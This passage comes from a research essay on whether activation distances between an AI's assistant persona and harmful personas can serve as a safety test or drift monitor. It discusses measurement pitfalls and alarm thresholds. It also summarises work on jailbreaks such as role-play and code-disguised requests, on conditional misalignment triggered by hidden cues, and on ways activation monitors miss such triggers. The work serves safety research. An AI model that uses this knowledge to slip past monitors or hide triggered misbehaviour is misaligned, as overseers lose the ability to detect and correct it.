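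This limits what anyone can conclude from an angle. A persona whose vector is perpendicular to a vector for evil could still be harmful. A low cosine also doesn't prove that two vectors affect the model through separate mechanisms. Kelkar and colleagues point out that a small shared component can have a large effect, since at a steering strength of 2,000, a cosine of 0.17 would still put 340 units along the purpose-built vector. To learn what a direction does in a particular model, researchers have to steer that model along it and observe how the model behaves.

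The study also found that personas with similar vectors can have different effects. In Gemma, the judge's vector was closer to the peacekeeper's (cosine 0.65) than to the sceptic's or the devil's advocate's, but the judge reduced sycophancy about ten times as much as the peacekeeper did. The closeness may be partly an artefact, because each vector runs from the default assistant to a role, and any two roles share some of that departure.

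### Layer and token position

Even with one model and one way of inducing personas, the distance depends on the layer at which researchers measure it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between agreeableness and refusal is −0.229 at layer 12 and −0.002 at layer 24. Someone who measured only at layer 24 would conclude that the two were unrelated.

Straight-line distances tend to grow with depth because activation vectors get longer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the distance from the origin to the centre of the token representations grows from 35 to 379 over the layers of GPT-2, an early language model, and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. Two personas could therefore be much farther apart in a late layer than in an early one without being any easier to distinguish.

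Measuring every model at its middle layer may not capture the same stage of processing in each. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), persona vectors changed sharply at particular layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's activations on ordinary text showed no significant change at those layers, so researchers would have to examine the persona vectors themselves to find those layers.

The measured distance depends on which tokens are measured, because a model may not sound like its persona throughout an answer. For example, a model playing a demon might write a 50-token theatrical greeting that is 10 units from the assistant persona, then 150 tokens of plain instructions that are 2 units away in the same direction. The average over the answer is 4 units away. Without the greeting, the average would be 2 units, though the instructions could be just as harmful.

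### Subtracting the average

Activations usually lie in a cluster far from the origin, so any two of them point in roughly the same direction and the cosine distance between them is small. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found that, in one model that handles both images and text, random pairs of text activations from the middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Researchers often deal with this by centring the vectors, or subtracting the average vector from each one, before they compare them.

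The effect can be dramatic. Suppose an invented model places the assistant at (10, 2, 1), a tutor at (10, 1, 2), a pirate at (10, −1, −2) and a demon at (10, −2, −1). The average is (10, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves the assistant at (0, 2, 1) and the demon at (0, −2, −1). Before centring, the cosine between them is

(100 − 4 − 1) / 105 = 0.90

and afterwards it is

(−4 − 1) / 5 = −1

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
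|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and tutor | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Assistant and pirate | 4.24 | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| Assistant and demon | 4.47 | 0.90 | −1.00 |

For the same model, one might report that the demon is almost the same as the assistant using raw cosines, or its exact opposite using centred ones. Centring doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two personas or the gap between them along the Assistant Axis.

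Changes of this size occur in real data. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring lowered the average cosine between cluster centres in a small language model from 0.362 to 0.002. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), centring reduced the similarity between successive averages from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

Raw cosines are especially hard to compare between models because models differ in how strongly their activations point the same way. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured this in 12 small models and found values from 0.491 to 0.997, out of a maximum of 1. A cosine of 0.9 between the assistant and demon personas would suggest that they are close in the lowest-scoring model but unusually far apart in the highest-scoring one.

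Centring isn't a complete solution. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(K − 1). In the invented example it is −1/3. With 275 roles of equal length it would be −0.004 in any model, so a regulator couldn't use this average to tell models apart.

Centring can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it among groups of the same type. The researchers needed to compare groups of the same type, so they did not centre the vectors.

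### Unequal variation and scale

Activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, and the dimensions with the most variation dominate Euclidean distance. One remedy is to divide each difference by the usual spread σ in that dimension:

d = √[(a₁ − r₁)²/σ₁² + … + (aₙ − rₙ)²/σₙ²]

Suppose the spread is 10 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. A demon differs from the assistant by 5 in the first dimension only, and a saboteur differs by 2 in the second only. Dividing each difference by the spread in its dimension changes the demon's distance from 5 to 0.5 and the saboteur's from 2 to 4. The saboteur is now farther from the assistant than the demon, and the geometry doesn't show which order better reflects the risk.

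The spread is also difficult to estimate, because 275 roles provide no estimate for most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers could use ordinary conversations instead, but then they would be adjusting for variation in subject matter as well as in character.

Comparing distances across models also requires a common unit. Kelkar and colleagues used steering strengths ten times as large in Gemma as in Qwen. They set this ratio by hand after seeing when each model's output broke down. Lu and colleagues were more systematic, scaling their steering vectors by the average length of activations in ordinary chats. Distances could be scaled in the same way, but other units are just as defensible.

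Which of two models has the more distant demon persona can depend on the unit of distance. For example, the demon could be 20 units from the assistant in both model A and model B. In A, activations have an average length of 100 and the usual spread between roles is 5, while in B the figures are 50 and 10. The demon is farther away in B if distance is divided by average length (0.4 compared with 0.2), but farther away in A if it is divided by the spread between roles (4 compared with 2). The first component of persona space orders roles almost identically in Lu and colleagues' three models, but that doesn't show which unit to use.

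### The roles and their prompts

The direction of the Assistant Axis depends little on which roles researchers sample. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis. Two independent runs of this smaller procedure had a similarity of 0.969 with each other. But when the researchers deliberately contrasted the assistant with only five roles from the far end of the axis, the similarity to the published axis fell to 0.831, an angle of about 34 degrees.

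Centred distances between individual personas depend more on which personas are on the list. In the earlier example, the demon and the pirate have a centred cosine of 0.80. Adding two more villains at the demon's position would move the average and lower this cosine to 0.61, even though neither persona had changed. A safety team might well add many villains to its list, and this would change the measured distances between all the other personas.

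The role prompt is a further source of error, because it stays in the context while the model answers. Part of a role vector may therefore reflect the presence of an instruction to play someone, whoever that is. If r is the position due to the character itself and s is the effect of having a role instruction, the measured distance from an assistant with no such instruction is

‖a − (r + s)‖

With a = (0, 0), r = (3, 0) and s = (0, 4), the result is 5 instead of 3. In *Persona Non Grata*, even a system prompt for the neutral persona moved Llama's activations an average of 1.74 units, and adding example exchanges moved them by 3.33.

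Lu and colleagues partly allowed for this by using neutral system prompts for most of the default assistant's answers. The 30-role version of the axis used no system prompt for the assistant and was almost the same, so having a prompt seems to have little effect on the direction of the axis. It could still increase each role's distance from the assistant. Comparing each role with an equally long prompt for an ordinary, harmless character would help separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the role.

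### A monitor for a single model

A defender of distance can accept all this and give up on comparing models, because monitoring a single model doesn't require units that carry over to others. As long as the layer, the tokens, the centring and the list of roles stay fixed, a developer can compare a model's projection today with its projection yesterday. Lu and colleagues already work this way, with a separate axis and cap for each model.

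This reply works well for drift, apart from the question of how much drift should trigger an alarm. It is less useful for static distance, which developers would want to know before release, when they may have no record of how distance relates to harm in the new model. Using an older model's record would bring back the problem of comparing models. Any fine-tuning could also make the calibration outdated.

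The same model may need different calibrations for different languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise explains only part of the difference, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine similarity of 0.886.

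The same experiment provides some indirect support for static distance. The default assistant was closer to the average role in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.904 between separation and share of web pages), and earlier research found that harmful requests succeed more often in such languages. Within one model, a shorter distance therefore seems to go with greater vulnerability, but scarce training data could cause both. Qwen also fully played the assigned role in only 38% of its answers in the languages with the least text, compared with 82% in those with the most, so the characters being measured may not be equally convincing across languages.

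The practical difficulty for a monitor is setting the threshold. The researchers compared the model's ordinary assistant answers in 31 languages with the cap that Lu and colleagues' method gives for English. The average answer was above the cap in English but below it in the other 30 languages, so activation capping would have altered the model's normal behaviour there, most of all in the languages with the least text. They suggest calibrating the cap separately for each language.

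## What would validate distance as a safety test

To validate static distance as a safety test, researchers would have to show that it predicts how easily a model takes on harmful personas, including in models they did not use to design the measure. To validate drift, they would have to show that it predicts harmful answers in real conversations, early enough for someone to act and without too many false alarms. No published study seems to have fully tested static distance. For drift, the best evidence is still the moderate correlation that Lu and colleagues found between position on the Assistant Axis and harmful answers.

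### Predicting harm across many models

One test of static distance would compare models. Researchers would choose one layer, one set of tokens, one list of roles and one unit, compute the distance from the assistant to the demon in several dozen models, and publish a predicted ranking of the models by harmfulness. Another team would then try the same jailbreaks on every model and fine-tune each one on the same harmful data. If models with shorter distances proved more harmful, even among models of similar size from the same developer, that would be good evidence for the measure. If the relationship disappeared among models with similar safety training, distance would only be a rough sign of how much safety training a model had received.

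Researchers would have to choose how to measure distance before testing whether it is related to harm, because there are so many ways to measure it. Ten layers, three sets of tokens, three distance formulas and three units give 270 versions of the measure. If none of them were related to harm, about 13 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

The test also needs many models. With eight models, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.45, researchers would need about 37 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if many of the models came from the same few families.

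Domingues and colleagues have already measured an outcome that persona distance could be tested against. They fine-tuned eight downloadable models on each of 13 datasets that cause misalignment, then scored how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Someone could compute persona distances in the eight original models and see whether they predict how the models rank on these averages.

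Eight models are too few to settle the question, though. Domingues and colleagues point out that their training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which had the near-zero score, because it altered the attention parts of only 16 of the model's 64 layers. If the demon persona also happened to be far from the default persona in that model, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the distance had protected it.

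Their results also make it harder to decide what distance should predict. Most studies summarise a misaligned model by its rate of bad answers to a few standard questions, usually eight. Among the 104 fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on these questions, but 68% of those pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

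The standard rate is still a good guide to the total amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But anyone validating the distance to a demon persona would have to say in advance whether it should predict abuse, deception or something else. A stricter test would use several personas. The results would support distance as a measure if the distance to a con artist predicted deception better than abuse, and the distance to a demon predicted abuse better than deception.

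The closest work to this test so far compares languages within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* tested Qwen3-32B on 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, using a jailbreak that cast the model as an amoral chatbot called AIM. For each answer that gave clear, useful help, it measured the distance along the English Assistant Axis from the model's default position in the same language. The table gives these distances as a share of the average activation length.

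| Amount of web text in the language | Languages | Average distance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0.080 | 0.066 to 0.094 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.081 |
| Low | 3 | 0.057 | 0.041 to 0.070 |

The model started closer to its harmful answers in languages with little web text, where jailbreaks also succeed more often, as we would expect if static distance measured risk. Chinese fits the pattern too. The default assistant was farther from the average role in Chinese than in any of the other 30 languages, and the jailbreak produced no clearly harmful answers in Chinese, which is why the table covers only eight languages.

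But eight is a small number, and the intervals for the top and bottom groups overlap. The researchers also measured distance only for harmful answers. Qwen plays characters less fully in languages with little text, so its harmless answers under the jailbreak may have moved less as well, in which case the short distance would not explain the harm. Qwen's developer, a Chinese company, may have done more safety training in Chinese, which could account for both the large separation and the lack of harmful answers.

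### Changing the distance by training

Researchers could test whether distance causes resistance by training three copies of one model. Comparing different models can't show this, because they differ in many other ways. The researchers would train one copy to move its default persona farther from its dangerous personas, train another to bring them closer, and give the third the same amount of training with no target for distance. A penalty on changes to ordinary answers would keep the copies alike in everyday use, and the researchers would check that all three still refused the same straightforward harmful requests.

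They would then apply the same jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning to every copy. If the copy with the distant demon resisted best and the copy with the close demon resisted worst, the case for static distance would be strong. If all three failed equally easily, the extra distance would have given no protection.

Training a model on a measure can make the measure useless. If training doubled everything the model writes to the residual stream, the distance between the assistant and the demon might go from 5 to 10, but the answers would stay the same in most current models because they rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. A model could also reach the target distance by playing a more theatrical demon, which moves the demon's vector and leaves the assistant where it was. To catch such cases, researchers would have to measure the trained copies with units, layers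 and role prompts not used in training.

No published study seems to have trained a model on persona distance itself. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, did train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two related measures: how closely an activation points along a harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, their penalty is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

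where p(harm) and p(refusal) are the activation's cosines with the two directions, and m is the minimum that the training aims for in both. Suppose m is 0.5 and a jailbreak leaves p(harm) at 0.6 but pushes p(refusal) down to 0.1. The penalty is then 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Training reduces the penalty by making the two directions active together, so that when the model registers harm it also tends to refuse.

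The average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the models kept their general abilities. Training on an activation measure can therefore accompany better behaviour as well as a better score on the measure. However, the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the improvement. Chua and colleagues also considered only attacks made through prompts.

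The directions also became outdated as training changed the model, so Chua and colleagues recomputed them at intervals. Role vectors would presumably need recomputing too, which would take 1,200 responses per persona each time with Lu and colleagues' method.

Where researchers intervene also matters. When Nadaf removed persona directions from the parameter updates during harmful training, rather than from the activations, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed.

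At least one developer, Reflection, already trains its model to keep a stable assistant persona. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites research showing that deviations from the assistant persona predict misaligned behaviour, and treats the assistant identity as a property that Beam must always keep. Reflection first fine-tuned Beam on examples that established this identity, half with its usual system prompt and half with a generic one. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks that included ordinary questions about Beam's identity and attempts to change it. A judge scored Beam's answers, and training strengthened the ones that scored well.

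This training rewards Beam for what it writes about itself. It could succeed without changing the distance between any two personas, and a model that always gives its name correctly may still be easy to turn into an assistant that helps with anything.

### Measuring the push

The argument for static distance depends on the claim that distant personas take more effort to reach, which researchers could test within one model. They would choose about a hundred personas at different distances from the assistant, some harmful and some harmless. For each one, they could gradually increase the number of example exchanges in the prompt, as in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, or the number of persuasive messages, until the model fully adopted the persona in half of its attempts. A full role instruction would be too strong for this test because a single one can bring out even very distant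 roles.

The result would support distance as a measure of risk if farther personas, including harmless ones, took more examples or more persuasive messages to reach. If a distant demon was hard to reach but a distant poet was easy, the model's training against harmful content would explain the difference better than distance would. If distance predicted the number of examples needed but not the number of messages, it might still be useful for measuring the risk from attacks that use examples.

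Steering would be a poor way to push the model toward a persona in this test, although its strength is easy to control. Moving an activation to a more distant persona takes a longer steering vector, so some of the correlation between distance and effort would be built in. The number of examples or messages needed to reach a persona is not tied to distance in this way.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Bigelow and colleagues predicted how many examples would bring out each of five personas, and Nadaf found that misalignment grew as he added more of the persona directions to an untouched model. But neither result shows whether it takes more examples, or more of a persona direction, to bring out personas farther from the assistant.

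### What distance adds to simpler tests

A measure can predict harm and still be redundant. Suppose a behavioural test correlates at 0.8 with later harm, so it explains 64% of the variation, and distance correlates at 0.45. If s is the correlation between the test and the distance, then adding distance to the prediction raises the explained share by

(0.45 − 0.8s)² / (1 − s²)

If the two are unrelated (s = 0), the share rises by 20 percentage points, to 84%. If s is 0.5, the share rises by only 0.3 points, so a developer would have little reason to compute the distance. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would predict harm in new models twice, once with distance and once without, and compare the errors.

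Simple behavioural tests set a high standard for harm after fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. They converted each rate into a position z on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, and found a roughly straight line for each pair of subjects:

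z(other subject) = α + β · z(training subject)

If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 54% of the time (z = 0.1).

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, without using any activations. Across their tests, the median share of variation explained was 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. The method needs the fine-tuned model's rate on the training subject, whereas a developer could compute static distance before any fine-tuning. The method also has exceptions. After training on reckless sports advice, harm spread to medical questions with a slope of only 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models. If persona distances could identify such exceptions in advance, they would add information that the behavioural line can't provide.

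Distance would also have to improve on projections onto the harmfulness and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues found that these two projections, measured before the model writes anything, separate different kinds of jailbreak. Role-play jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal in place, while jailbreaks that repeatedly rewrite the request suppress the harmfulness signal but not refusal. Disguising the request as code suppresses both, so the projections look almost like those of a harmless prompt.

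Zhong and Li found a near-zero cosine between the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction, so distance could carry information that a refusal measure lacks, though this doesn't show that the information is useful. Distance would be most valuable on attacks that the other two projections miss, such as the one disguised as code. But Lu and colleagues' models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding conversations, which is a reason to doubt that distance would help with that attack.

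### From a correlation to an alarm

Lu and colleagues' correlation between position on the axis and harm is typically about 0.45, which means position accounts for about 20% of the variation in harm. Using position to predict harm reduces the typical error by only 11% compared with guessing the average every time. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the conversation farther from the assistant in a random pair will be the more harmful one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Distance could help a developer decide which kinds of conversation to study, but it is weak evidence about how harmful any single conversation is.

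An operator has to turn the measure into an alarm by choosing a threshold, and because harm is rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor seems accurate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations becomes harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also sets off an alarm in 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

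90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The same monitor looks far better when harm is common.

| Harmful conversations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

Tests with equal numbers of good and bad cases are misleading about how a monitor will perform in use. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a text-based drift monitor for AI agents whose thresholds were set using 100 synthetic prompts, 50 aligned and 50 deviating. Users can then mark each alert as right or wrong, and the monitor can be retrained on their answers. That should help with false alarms, but labels on alerts alone will not show the developer which harmful cases the monitor missed.

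The false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right. Checking every turn makes this harder. If a monitor had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each turn, and the errors were independent, 54% of harmless 15-turn conversations would trigger at least one false alarm. Errors in neighbouring turns probably occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

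People in distress would also set off more false alarms than programmers, because therapy-like conversations moved all three of Lu and colleagues' models away from the assistant persona. If each alarm sends a private conversation to a human reviewer, 4,995 false alarms per 100,000 conversations is a lot. An operator could tolerate many more if an alarm only triggers a mild correction such as activation capping.

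Thresholds may not carry over to new models either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests monitors that track the quality of a model's answers rather than its persona. It applies rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One threshold rule raised alarms in 11 of 18 drifting dialogues and 6 of 12 stable ones with Llama, compared with 16 of 18 drifting dialogues and 3 of 12 stable ones with Gemma.

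A convincing test of drift would use ordinary conversations in realistic proportions, set the threshold beforehand, and report missed cases and false alarms separately. It would also compare the activation-based monitor with a language model that only reads the conversation. If that model caught as many harmful cases just as early, an operator would gain little from monitoring activations.

### Harm that appears only with a trigger

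A model can behave well on every standard question and still be dangerous in one kind of context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good answers to ordinary questions. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1. When a system prompt told the models to write their answers inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, they still reached 22.3% and 31.2%.

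The trigger can be an everyday subject. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to a user who was bored on a road trip. Models trained on insecure code still had the problem after further training on 10,000 good examples, although they passed the standard tests.

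Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in that control, but in the retest GPT-4.1 became significantly misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. This result weakens one of the better arguments for the persona selection model.

Outside researchers can't read the activations of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so these results don't directly show what a distance measure would have detected. But Su and colleagues found that models with a hidden trigger had near-normal projections on the evil persona vector until the trigger appeared. A static distance computed from ordinary prompts would probably make such models look safe too.

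A partial remedy is to measure the assistant in many contexts, such as coding templates, and report the shortest distance to the dangerous persona instead of the average. If the distance is 10 in 99 contexts and 2 in one, the average is 9.92 and the minimum is 2. This works only if the developer tests the context that brings the assistant close to the dangerous persona. A drift monitor has an advantage here because it measures the assistant in the conversation where the trigger occurs.

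The choice of layer can also hide harm. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the last three layers of some models, which could still learn to give unsafe answers on the training subject. The earlier layers were unchanged, so a given prompt would produce the same activations at the middle layer as before. A developer who measured persona distances there, at the end of the prompt, would find no change.

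### Long-running agents

No published study seems to have tested activation-based distance on agents that work for hours and use tools. *ContextEcho* has the most relevant data, but it measures drift using the models' written output. Its 57 sessions come from 29 people who donated records of real work, mostly software engineering. To measure drift, the researchers copy a session at some point, ask the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it prefers, and discard the copy. To control for length, they also ask the question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

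In one long session, 17 of the 23 models dropped at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they sounded like an assistant. The drift often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily after that. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects, so the kind of material in the context seems to matter more than a particular session's history.

None of this shows that the agents became dangerous. A model that says it prefers Python no longer sounds like a cautious assistant, but it has done no harm. The drifted models were more likely to break instructions about answer format, but they used tools more accurately when they continued the same task, probably because the session contained useful information about it.

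Researchers could use the same copying procedure to test whether drift predicts harmful behavior. They would run a downloadable model as an agent, record its projection on the Assistant Axis each time they copy it, and then give the copy an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deleting files it was told to keep. The results would support using drift as a safety test if the projection predicted the harmful actions better than the text of the session did.

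Researchers would have to choose carefully which tokens to measure, because an agent's most harmful act may be very short. If a 20-token command to delete a database lies 10 units from the assistant persona, and the other 1,980 tokens of the response are ordinary code at a distance of 0, the average distance over the response is only 0.1 units.
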